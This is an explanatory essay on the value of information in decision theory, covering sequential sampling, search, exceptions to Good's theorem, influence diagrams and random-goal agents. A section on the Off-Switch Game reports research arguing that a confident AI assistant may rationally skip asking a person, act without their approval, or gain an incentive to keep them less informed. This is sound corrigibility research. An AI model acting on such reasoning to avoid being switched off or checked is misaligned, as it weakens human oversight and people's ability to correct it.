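If both error rates are 1 in 17, the thresholds are 16 and 1/16. Since each reading multiplies or divides the ratio by four, the operator stops as soon as one colour leads by two. This takes 2.9 readings on average. An operator who always takes five readings and goes with the majority has almost the same error rate, 5.8%, so the sequential rule saves about two readings in five. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low as the sequential rule's needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

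The thresholds are exact for the pump because the ratio equals one of them when sampling stops, but in general the ratio overshoots them. QuantEcon simulated a case with very informative single observations and target error rates of 5% and 10%, and the actual rates were 1.2% and 2.2%.

Wald's version starts from error rates. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, start from the costs of wrong decisions and of sampling, and obtain explicit solutions for two actions with a constant price per observation. In the pump example, let J(p) be the lowest expected cost, including future readings, at a credence of p in a fault. At a price of 2,

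J(p) = min{100p, 40, 2 + E[J(p′)]}.

The three terms are the costs of leaving the pump, replacing it, and taking another reading, after which the credence will be p′. The best rule is still to stop when one colour leads by two. It lowers the expected cost from 30 to 20.6, a net gain of 9.4, compared with 7.2 from buying three readings in advance.

Under the rule, the operator buys a second reading even if the first is green. No single further reading could then change the decision, so a one-step-ahead calculation would give the second reading a value of zero. But the second reading still has value because it might be red, which would return the operator to a credence of 0.3, where more readings are worth buying.

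Being able to stop early can decrease or increase the amount of data an agent gathers. It reduces the average number of observations needed for a given accuracy. But it can also make gathering data worthwhile when a fixed sample would not have been, because the agent can give up after only a few observations if the first results are discouraging.

### Searching among different sources

Agents often choose which sources to consult as well as how long to look. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, models the sources as closed boxes, each with its own opening cost, delay and reward distribution. The searcher opens boxes one at a time and, after stopping, keeps the best reward found.

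The solution gives every box a reservation price. This is the size of a sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box first. If there is no delay, the reservation price z of a box with cost c and reward x satisfies

c = E[max(x − z, 0)].

The searcher opens the closed box with the highest reservation price next, and stops when the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Each box's reservation price depends only on that box, so the searcher doesn't have to compare every possible order of opening them.

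In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. The interest rate is 10% per period. Alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7, yet the best plan is to develop omega first because its reservation price is higher, at about 58.0 compared with about 55.8 for alpha. The department can stop if omega succeeds and can still develop alpha if it fails.

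The lower part of a box's distribution has no effect on its reservation price. Only the chance of a reward good enough to stop for matters, so a searcher should often start with boxes that have a small chance of a large reward. The searcher should stop once they have a reward better than every remaining reservation price, no matter how many boxes are unopened.

Weitzman's rule assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, which is rarely true of documents or datasets on the same subject. Doval points out that the rule's simplicity also depends on requiring the searcher to open a box before taking it.

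### Attention, computation and delay

Data that is free to obtain can still take effort to use. Economists study this as rational inattention, in which an agent chooses how much to find out and incurs a cost for the information it takes in. They often assume that this cost is proportional to information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

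Suppose the operator could design any sensor and paid 20 per bit. Learning the pump's condition for certain would take about 0.88 bits and cost 17.6, leaving only 0.4 of the gain of 18. The best sensor conveys about a third of a bit. It gains 11.2 and costs 6.6, for a net gain of 4.6, so the operator does better to remain unsure, with a credence in a fault of either 0.10 or 0.77 after the reading.

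If the price rose above about 80 per bit, the operator would ignore the pump completely. Just below that price, the best sensor would almost always be silent and occasionally give a warning just strong enough to justify replacing the pump. An agent that designs its own signals can buy the most useful information first, so in this model no bit is worth more than the one before it. Radner and Stiglitz's result concerns agents that cannot design their signals.

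Thinking for longer can change a decision, so we can value a computation in the same way as a reading. Its value is the expected improvement in the choice minus the cost of the time and hardware. With five readings and two options, there are more than four billion plans for what to do after each possible sequence of results. Only the number of reds matters, which reduces the problem to six cases. Few real problems simplify this much, and calculating the exact value of the next observation can cost more than the observation itself. Practical systems therefore use shortcuts such as looking one step ahead, which can make them stop too early, as the pump showed. Language-model agents mostly judge when to stop without explicitly calculating these values.

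Delay also counts against gathering information, and it can change which information is worth having. Without interest, the reservation prices in Weitzman's example would be 140 for omega and 70 for alpha. At 10% interest per period they are nearly equal, and at 12% the agent should investigate alpha first. Delay can also affect whether an agent gathers data in stages. Moscarini and Smith mention their earlier result that, in a model with discounting and a constant price per observation, the agent does best to buy the whole sample at once.

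### What moves the stopping point

Whether another reading is worth taking depends on its price relative to the stakes. If the costs of replacing the pump and of leaving a faulty one both rise tenfold, the operator should act exactly as if each reading cost a tenth as much. Cheaper sensors and storage therefore have the same effect on data collection as higher stakes.

The value of reducing uncertainty depends on the decision at hand. At a credence of 0.05 in a fault, perfect information is worth 3, and an operator who pays 2 per reading should leave the pump without taking any. Observation is worth most when the options are nearly equal, so a well-informed agent facing a close choice may want more data when an ignorant agent facing an obvious choice wants none.

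The number of decisions that the data will serve can matter more than any of these. Suppose a reading costs 20 and applies to a whole batch of pumps, which are either all faulty or all sound. With one pump in the batch, the operator buys no readings, because even knowing for certain whether the pump is faulty is worth only 18. An operator who fixes the number of readings in advance buys 3 for ten pumps, 9 for a hundred and 19 for a thousand. Reuse makes readings worth buying, but the number bought then grows far more slowly than the number of pumps. For the operator estimating a continuous rate of wear, a thousandfold increase in reuse would multiply the number of readings by about 32.

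This reasoning holds only if someone takes the later decisions into account. In Ivanik and Lukyanov's model, each agent decides once and buys information only for its own benefit, though it can see earlier agents' choices. If buying information carries a fixed fee, the expected number of purchases over an endless series of agents can't exceed the variance of the initial belief divided by the square of the fee. For example, if the two states start out equally likely, a correct decision is worth 1 and the fee is 0.1, the expected number is at most 25. An organisation that plans for all its future decisions could have good reason to buy more.

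Future decisions may also involve different questions. The count of red readings is a sufficient summary for deciding about this pump, so its owner could discard everything else. But an owner who might later ask whether the lamp fails in cold weather would need the time and temperature of each reading. Since nobody can list every question in advance, an agent with a long future has a reason to keep raw records it doesn't need now, if storage is cheap. That reason weakens as pumps wear out and old readings stop describing them.

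## When a rational agent turns free information down

The best plan made in advance for using a free signal is never worse than acting now, but an agent that looks at the signal first doesn't always follow that plan. Many of the exceptions to Good's theorem arise for this reason. In others, looking has a downside that is easy to miss.

### Hidden costs

Defenders of the theorem usually reply that every apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning. Once that cost is counted, the agent faces an ordinary trade-off between making a better decision and saving resources. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes this reply as a piece of Bayesian lore and argues that it is mistaken in general, but it explains many cases well.

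Costello's match is one such case, because the test used it up. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, has a similar example. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. A free plot summary would spoil the suspense by revealing the villain, so the reader would choose the biography and enjoy the evening less.

Always accepting free information can also leave an agent worse off, even when no single piece does. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get one more piece of free information and put off its choice a little longer. If it accepts every time, it never acts. Skyrms concludes that the agent has to evaluate its whole strategy for deliberating, including the chance that the strategy never leads to a decision.

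Information can also have hidden drawbacks because of how other people react to it. Wheeler discusses George Akerlof's example of the used-car market, where customers refuse to buy because they know that the dealer can tell good cars from bad ones and they can't. The dealer's knowledge prevents sales that would have benefited both sides.

Wheeler also uses a game by the economist Martin Osborne, retold here with an investor and a manager. There are two equally likely states. The manager can choose a safe project, which pays the manager 2, or one of two gambles. The state determines which gamble pays the manager 3 and which pays nothing. If the investor invests, the investor gets 2 when the manager chooses the safe project and nothing when the manager gambles. Withdrawing guarantees the investor 1 but cuts all the manager's payoffs by at least half.

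If neither the manager nor the investor knows the state, each gamble is worth only 1.5 on average to the manager, who therefore chooses the safe project. The investor invests and both get 2. If the manager knows the state, and the investor knows this, the investor expects the manager to take the winning gamble and withdraws. The manager then gets at most 1.5, and would have done better to refuse the information. But if the manager could learn the state in secret, the investor would still invest and the manager would get 3. An agent in this position has to consider whether others will know it has the information, as well as what it might learn.

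The economist Jack Hirshleifer made a related point about markets in 1971. Suppose two farmers who dislike risk know that a flood will ruin one of their harvests, but not whose. Both gain by agreeing to share the surviving harvest. If a free forecast shows whose harvest will be ruined before they agree, the other farmer no longer has a reason to share. Before the forecast is issued, both would therefore prefer that nobody issue it.

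The hidden-cost reply also applies to these cases. The manager's payoff depends on what the investor does, and the investor reacts to the manager's learning. Learning therefore changes the state that the manager's options act on, so the information isn't free in the theorem's sense.

### Choices that are evidence about the world

In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A good predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if they predicted that the person would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Evidential decision theory evaluates each option using credences conditional on choosing it. It recommends taking only the opaque box, since doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory evaluates each option only by what choosing it can bring about. Since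 the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, it recommends taking both.

Suppose that the predictor offers a free look inside the opaque box, and that the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. Skyrms argues that an evidential decision theorist will refuse. After looking, the person would take both boxes, because that gains an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. But taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the expected value is $900,000 for refusing to look and taking one box, and 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000 for looking.

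Looking is free and doesn't change where the money is, so a hidden cost can't explain this exception. The exception affects only agents that treat their own choices as evidence in this way. Skyrms argues that the theorem still holds under causal decision theory, because an agent that follows it uses the same credences about the states for every option.

Schwarz disputes this with another pair of boxes, one black and one white. A psychologist has worked out which box a person would pick without evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in it. A bystander who saw this offers the person a note naming the box with the money, and the person is 90% confident that the note is right. The person is certain to get the dollar without the note, but would follow the note after reading it and get 90 cents on average. Good's formula would value acting now at only 50 cents, because the person has no idea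 which box contains the money. The formula leaves out that whichever box the person picks without evidence will contain the dollar.

### Evidence that overlaps

Good's proof assumes that the possible signals exclude one another. Ahmed and Salow challenge this assumption in *Don't Look Now* with an unmarked clock. Its single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and a viewer who glances at it can tell the direction only to within one position. If the hand points at 53, the viewer learns only that it points at 52, 53 or 54.

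Suppose the viewer can buy a bet that the number is odd, a bet that it is even, or neither. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, the viewer gives odd and even a probability of one half each, and so buys neither bet. If the viewer looks and the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even. The viewer's credence in an even number rises to two thirds, so the viewer buys the bet on even, which loses. If the number is even, the viewer buys the bet on odd, which also loses. The viewer therefore loses 60 cents wherever the hand points, and can foresee this before looking.

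One objection is that the viewer could notice which range the glance revealed and work out that the hand is in the middle of it. Ahmed and Salow reply that nobody could learn the exact range from such a glance, and that it is far from obvious that people can always tell exactly what their evidence is. Another objection is that the viewer's credence would peak at the true position. If the viewer gave that position 80% and its neighbours 10% each, looking would help. But Ahmed and Salow show that whenever each neighbour gets more than 25%, looking does harm at some price for the bets.

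In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das uses cases like this to argue that the principle of always gathering and using evidence when the cost is negligible conflicts with two plausible views taken together. These are that an agent's evidence can include facts about the outside world and that a rational agent conditionalises on its evidence. Ahmed and Salow note that John Geanakoplos and Kevin Dorst have found weaker conditions under which the theorem holds even when signals overlap, but these conditions still don't cover the clock case.

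A machine can often avoid the problem if it knows how its sensor works and conditionalises on the fact that the sensor reported "52 to 54". Its possible signals are then distinct, and it can infer that the hand is at 53. A machine that learns only that the hand is somewhere in that range is no better off than the viewer.

### Risk and imprecise credences

Some rivals to expected utility theory give extra weight to bad outcomes. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, the agent starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well; a cautious agent might square that probability.

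A pump operator who does this, with a credence of 0.3 in a fault, values leaving the pump at −100 + 0.7² × 100 = −51. Replacing it costs 40, so the operator replaces it. Suppose the operator can first see the free lamp that is right 60% of the time. After a red light the operator would still replace the pump. After a green one the credence in a fault falls to 0.22, leaving the pump is worth −39.5, and the operator leaves it. Looking therefore gives a 12% chance of −100, a 46% chance of −40 and a 42% chance of 0. Beforehand, the operator values that prospect at

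−100 + 0.88² × 60 + 0.42² × 40 ≈ −46.5.

Since acting now is worth −40, the operator refuses the reading. A promise to replace the pump whatever the lamp showed would make the reading harmless, but the operator would no longer want to keep it after a green light.

Preferences that violate expected utility theory are common. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No expected utility maximiser can have both preferences, a result known as the Allais paradox. Ahmed and Salow show that anyone with both preferences has a reason, in at least one of the two choices, to refuse free information about the draw.

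Critics treat this as a flaw in theories that permit such preferences, since a bookmaker could charge these people for keeping them uninformed. Ahmed and Salow don't take sides, but they point out that evidence can mislead as well as help, so someone who cares especially about bad outcomes may reasonably give that danger more weight. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable on purely epistemic grounds.

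A different problem arises for agents whose credences are ranges instead of single numbers. In an example that Wheeler adapts from Teddy Seidenfeld, the probability that Germany wins the next World Cup could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Somebody is about to toss a fair coin. A bet pays €1 if the coin lands heads and Germany wins, or tails and Germany doesn't, and loses €1 otherwise. Whatever Germany's chances, the probability of winning the bet is exactly one half, so it is worth 0. The agent prefers it to the only alternative, paying 50 cents.

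If the agent sees the coin land heads, the bet depends entirely on Germany, and the probability of winning it widens to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. An agent that judges options by their lowest expected value now values the bet at −€0.80 and pays the 50 cents. The same happens after tails, so the free look costs the agent 50 cents either way. Statisticians call this widening dilation. Grünwald and Halpern show in *When Ignorance is Bliss* how an agent can prevent it by ignoring information, sometimes even information relevant to its prediction.

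Philosophers disagree about what to conclude. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, accept that the theorem fails for imprecise credences but favour theories that merely permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require it. Neth reports in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld considered the demand that a theory of rational choice never require or permit paying to avoid free data. The only theory they knew of that meets this demand is Bayesian decision theory with a single countably additive, proper prior, meaning one set of initial credences that add up to 1 even over infinitely many possibilities. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the same condition on the prior among the theorem's requirements.

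An agent that considers every positive integer equally likely doesn't meet the condition. Suppose somebody picks two positive integers independently and shows the agent one of them. Whatever number the agent sees, it becomes certain that the other is larger, because only finitely many positive integers are smaller than the one it saw. It would then pay 90 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the other number is larger, though it valued that bet at 50 cents before looking.

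### Doubts about one's own updating

Neth's own exception involves an ordinary decision theory and ordinary evidence. Ann maximises expected utility and has precise credences. She is about to see two flips of a coin with an unknown bias and can bet on the second. She considers heads and tails equally likely, but thinks the second flip has a two-thirds probability of matching the first. She can decline to bet, make a moderate bet that wins or loses $1, or make a reckless one that wins $2 or loses $10.

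If she decides now, the best she can expect is 0. If she sees the first flip and conditionalises, she will make the moderate bet on a match, which is worth 33 cents. However, she thinks there is a probability ε that she will overreact, become more than 90% confident of a match, and make the reckless bet. By her present credences that bet is worth −$2. The value of looking, in dollars, is therefore

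(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε,

which is negative if ε exceeds 1/7. If she knew the coin was fair, the first flip couldn't help her at all, and any chance of it leading her into a bad bet would be enough reason not to look.

The information doesn't change Ann's options or utilities, so it is free in Good's sense. The theorem fails only because of her doubt, and Neth argues that such doubt is usually reasonable. People make well-documented errors with probabilities, and drugs or brain injuries can impair anyone's reasoning. Someone can plan to conditionalise and still suspect that the plan will fail, just as a runner can plan to finish a race without being sure she will.

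Neth uses this to explain some sensible habits. Teachers grade papers without names so that a student's earlier marks won't sway them too much. Investors avoid checking their shares every day because they might read too much into small changes. It can also be wise not to listen to a manipulative person who says only true things. The explanation is plausible in all these cases because people often know which kinds of information they tend to overweight.

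The size of the doubt matters, though. If Ann puts the chance of overreacting at 1%, the first flip is still worth about 31 cents to her. A small doubt gives an agent a reason to refuse information that has little value or is especially likely to mislead it, but not to stop learning in general.

### Committing to a plan in advance

Calling Ann's risk of overreacting a hidden cost could make the theorem trivial, because "cost" might then cover anything that makes an agent expect to do worse after looking. A hidden cost does explain the cases of the match, the novel and the manager, where the information changed something besides the agent's credences. No such change explains the losses of the person facing Newcomb's problem, the clock viewer, the cautious operator or Ann.

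All four would lose nothing by looking if they could commit in advance to what they would do afterwards. The viewer would commit to buying no bet, and the evidential decision theorist to taking one box whatever is in it. Ahmed and Salow defend a related principle, Conditionality, on which a rational agent will make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. Doing the same thing whatever the answer counts as a form of dependence. The agent need not learn the answer, since it could program a computer to place the bet.

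Conditionality requires only that the agent rank its options consistently, so it holds for the clock and for the Allais preferences. It also suggests that these exceptions matter less for software that can fix its plan in advance than for a person who must decide again after seeing the information.

### The Off-Switch Game

Consulting a person is one way of gathering information. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this fact in a model called the Off-Switch Game to argue that a robot uncertain about human preferences would let people switch it off. Neth (2025) explains and criticises the model in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*.

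In the game, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know how much utility some action would give them. It can take the action, do nothing, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either approves the action or rejects it, which amounts to switching the robot off.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with Rob, an AI assistant that might book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice likes the hotel and approves, in which case her average utility is 30. Otherwise she rejects it and gets 0. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once.

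Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person approves exactly those actions that don't harm them, the robot never loses by deferring. It strictly gains if it thinks the action might help or might harm. The reasoning closely parallels Good's theorem. In the example, if Alice's utility is equally likely to be anywhere from −a to b, and booking is better than doing nothing on average, deferring gains a²/(2(a + b)). The gain shrinks quickly as Rob becomes more confident. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and deferring 40.5. Rob still defers, but would stop deferring if asking reduced utility by more than 0.5.

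Neth's first objection is that AI agents might not value learning. They might be sensitive to risk or have imprecise credences, perhaps because their designers want them to share these attitudes with people. They might also reasonably doubt that they will update correctly, since exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction. Neth grants for the sake of argument that it makes sense to model AI agents as following decision rules, although nothing in the design of current systems obviously corresponds to one.

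The other objection applies even if Rob meets all of Good's assumptions. Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears it or because she is deceiving herself about what she wants. When the range is −10 to 90, deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

If ε exceeds about 1.2%, the expected value of asking falls below 40, and Rob does better to book without asking. When the range is −40 to 60, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, so Rob defers unless the error rate is above about 31%. The human must therefore be much more reliable for asking to help a confident robot than to help an uncertain one.

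This is compatible with Good's theorem, which applies to hearing Alice's answer but not to committing to obey it. A robot that defers gives up the option of booking after Alice says "no". At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7. Listening and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Rob would book whatever Alice answered.

Neth accepts that Rob, by its own credences, is rational not to defer to a person whose answers are unreliable. But the game was supposed to save designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. Once answers can mislead, designers need to give Rob the right initial credences about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard. Neth adds that even a rare failure to defer could be disastrous if the action is irreversible. This objection seems stronger than the one about valuing learning, since it needs only a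 small chance of error in a robot that is already confident.

### When the human sees only part of the situation

The original game also assumes the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, but keep a perfectly rational human who shares the AI's goals.

In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the payoffs below, and not running it has a payoff of 0.

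| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an expected payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best joint policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The person can't tell the two kinds of code apart, so if the assistant asks about both, its knowledge of which kind it has goes unused. Under the better policy, the person can infer from being asked that the code is modern.

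Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring to the person is among the assistant's best policies if the assistant has no relevant information that the person lacks, and that the assistant never needs to defer if the person has none that it lacks. They also find a counterpart of Good's theorem, in which giving either side more information never lowers the expected payoff when both play optimally.

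Giving the person more information can nevertheless make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant's best policy is to ask about both kinds of code, which gives a payoff of 1. If the person sees the full number, the best payoff rises to 4/3, but to achieve it the assistant asks about only one kind and runs the other without asking. Letting the assistant send a short message before it acts can also make it defer less often. If it can send everything it has seen, always deferring is again among the best policies.

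The counterpart of Good's theorem fails when the person draws no conclusions from being asked by the assistant. Garber and colleagues show that giving such a person more information can lower the payoff, even when the assistant responds as well as possible. The assistant could then have an incentive to keep the person less informed, even though both want the same outcome.

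## Predicting which information an agent will want

Good's theorem applies to all free information, so it can't be used to predict which facts a particular system will try to find out. Researchers predict this in two ways. They can work out from the structure of the agent's task which facts could improve its decisions, or they can look for means that would suit most of the goals it might have, without assuming anything about its actual goal. Both methods assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which sets aside the exceptions due to risk aversion and imprecise credences.

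### Diagrams of a task

A causal influence diagram maps a decision problem, with arrows running from causes to effects. Chance nodes represent facts about the world, decision nodes the agent's choices, and utility nodes what the agent is trying to maximise. An arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the fact at its other end when it chooses. Analysts first used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems trained on a known objective. The method is still in use, for example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

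*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to make its user as fit as possible. The best intake depends on how active the user is, which the system can't measure. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the steps. The step count is useful, but once the system has it, the estimate adds nothing, because everything it reveals about the user's activity comes from the step count.

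The general test for this is called d-separation. It traces every path between two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether information can get through each node on the way.

| Pattern | Example | Does information get through the middle node? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Burglar → alarm → call from the security company | Yes, unless the agent observes the alarm |
| Fork | Step count ← physical activity → fitness | Yes, unless the agent observes the activity |
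| Collider | Burglar → alarm ← earthquake | Only if the agent observes the alarm or one of its effects |

Two nodes are d-separated if every path between them has a block somewhere, and d-connected otherwise.

The least intuitive pattern is the collider, in which two causes share an effect. Burglars and earthquakes are normally unrelated, but both can set off an alarm, and once it has gone off, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. One observation can therefore make another valuable. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for correctly guessing the second of two fair coin tosses. Seeing the first toss is worth nothing by itself. But if the agent already knows whether the two tosses match, seeing the first reveals the second and raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1.

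Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove a criterion for problems with a single decision. Their test adds an arrow from the variable being tested to the decision, if there isn't one already. The diagram allows the variable to have value exactly when it is d-connected to some utility that the decision can affect, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. The test leaves out anything the decision affects, since the agent can't observe the effects of its choice before making it.

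It was already known that the agent can ignore the variable without loss if the other observations screen it off from utility. The new part of the result is that, for every diagram that passes the test, some set of probabilities and utilities gives the variable positive value. The proof uses coin-matching games like the one above to construct such a case for each diagram.

### Predicting students' grades

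The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a university that uses a model to predict its applicants' grades. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions. In this hypothetical group of students, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects the grade, while gender affects none of these.

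High school can have value, because information passes along the chain from high school to education to grade to accuracy. Gender can't have value, because its only arrow leads to the prediction and it therefore carries no information about the grade. Race also has no value as long as high school is one of the model's inputs, because high school blocks the only path from race to the grade.

The best predictions still depend on race indirectly, since a student of another race might have gone to a different school and received a different prediction. Everitt and colleagues show that the university can remove this dependence by withholding the high school from the model. But that opens the path from race to the grade, so race can now have value. If the model then gained access to race, perhaps through an unexpected correlation in its other data, it would have an incentive to use that information.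 Restricting one source of data can therefore create an incentive to obtain another, which matters to anyone trying to keep a system within its intended scope.

### What the criterion leaves out

The criterion identifies where information can have value, but not how much value it has. Suppose the university rewards the model for each correct guess about whether a student will pass. If 90% of students from one school pass and 60% from the other, the best guess is "pass" for everyone, so knowing the school has no value. If only 40% from the second school passed, the best guess for its students would be "fail", and knowing the school would have value, even though the diagram would be the same.

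Everitt and Ortega acknowledge that diagrams can overestimate incentives in this way, but cite a theorem that d-connected variables are dependent under almost all probability distributions. They suggest that a similar result probably holds for incentives. The pass rates are evidence against a direct analogue for value of information. Knowing the school would still be worth nothing if the second rate were 58% or 63%, so zero value is not a rare coincidence.

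Everitt and colleagues also point out that their results can't be used to compare the strengths of different incentives, and that drawing the diagram requires knowing the causal structure. Knowing the structure is easier than it sounds, because designers determine much of it when they choose a system's inputs and objective.

The meaning of a positive result depends on whether the agent already observes the variable. If it does, its best decision may depend on that variable; otherwise, the agent may try to infer it, as the fitness system infers activity from steps, or might find a way to observe it that the diagram omits. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper compares finding such a way to a poker player peeking at an opponent's cards. A designer could therefore use the criterion to identify in advance which facts need protection. Related criteria cover variables that an agent would benefit from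 influencing, such as an event that its forecast can affect.

### Several decisions and forgetful agents

Most agents make more than one decision. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved the first complete criterion for when information can be valuable to such agents. It applies to "soluble" diagrams, in which the agent can work out the best rule for each decision without knowing what rules it followed earlier. A diagram is always soluble if the agent remembers all its past observations and choices, and sometimes even if it doesn't.

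The procedure deletes any arrow that leads into a decision and fails the test, and repeats until every remaining arrow passes. A fact about the world can have value for a decision exactly when its arrow into that decision remains.

The repetition matters because deleting one arrow can make another useless. Suppose a delivery robot reads a traffic sensor, writes itself a note, and later sees both the note and the same sensor reading before it picks a route. The note adds nothing to the reading, so the arrow from the note to the route choice is deleted. The note then can't affect the delivery, so seeing the sensor before writing the note has no value either.

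Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the criterion to an AI system that receives orders from a person and is uncertain what the person wants. They confirm earlier researchers' informal claim that the orders can have value for the system. Their result doesn't cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions. An agent that chose before learning anything doesn't need to remember its choice, because it could have decided on it in advance.

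Remembering a decision can be valuable if the decision recorded something the agent has since forgotten. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) analyses agents that forget in this way. In a simple example, an agent sees a coin land, presses one of two buttons, forgets the coin, and then has to say how it landed. If the agent will remember which button it pressed, it can press one for heads and the other for tails, and win every time. Otherwise it wins half the time, so the memory is worth 0.5.

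For diagrams of this kind, Lee and Bareinboim proposed a criterion in 2020 that can show that some observations are worthless. Carey and colleagues prove that one of its conditions is necessary, because an observation can have value in a wide class of diagrams that violate it. Nobody yet knows whether the whole criterion is complete, so for some forgetful agents there is no known way to tell from the diagram alone whether a piece of information could matter.

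### Agents with random goals

A diagram is of little use to someone who has no idea what the agent wants. Tarsney's model represents this ignorance by drawing the agent's utilities at random.

The agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three possible outcomes. Each strategy gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. At every choice, it takes the branch that offers the best lottery by its own utilities, and picks at random if branches tie. The random draw has to meet three conditions:

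- Swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely.
- The draw doesn't rule out any region of possible utility functions.
- The probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero.

A convergent instrumental goal is a way of ranking branches that predicts which one a random agent will choose. Given two branches, the ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked branch as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to do so, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every random draw that meets the conditions.

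Tarsney's simplest measure of power ranks one branch above another if the first offers every lottery the second does and at least one more. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore it. By this measure, free information therefore never reduces the agent's power, and increases it whenever the information adds a lottery.

The pump example has three possible outcomes: the operator replaces the pump, an unreplaced pump fails, or an unreplaced pump works. Without the lamp, the operator can replace the pump for certain, leave it and face a 30% chance of failure and a 70% chance that it works, or choose randomly between the two with any probabilities. Following the 80%-accurate lamp gives a 38% chance of replacement, a 6% chance of failure and a 56% chance of a working pump, which no mixture of the two original options can match.

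Even so, the lamp doesn't help every random agent. The pump's condition matters only to agents for whom replacement falls between the other two outcomes. An agent that likes replacement best will replace the pump whatever the lamp shows, and one that likes it least never will. Tarsney doesn't calculate how often random agents choose the more powerful branch, but notes that one could do so by assuming that each outcome's utility is independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. For the lamp, this gives:

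| Accuracy of the lamp | Agents that gain from the reading | Agents that take it if it is free | Agents that take it at a tiny price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 6% | 53% | 6% |
| 80% | 18% | 59% | 18% |
| 100% | 33% | 67% | 33% |

When a reading from the lamp is free, the agents that gain from it always take it, and the rest take it half the time. Information about the pump is strictly convergent at any accuracy above 50%, but much of the apparent demand comes from agents that are indifferent to it. Almost any price would deter these agents, and even a perfect lamp would then attract only a third of random agents.

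Information can also meet the absolute standard. Suppose an agent faces three unlabelled buttons that each produce a different outcome, and it doesn't know which is which. Whatever it does, it gets each outcome with probability one third. With labels, it could choose any outcome. Every agent that isn't completely indifferent between the outcomes would gain from the labels and would give up at least a little to get them. The general condition is that the larger set of lotteries surrounds the smaller one, so the agent can always move some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The lamp doesn't meet this condition because replacement with certainty was already available, and it is at the edge of what is possible.

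### Choices the model cannot rank

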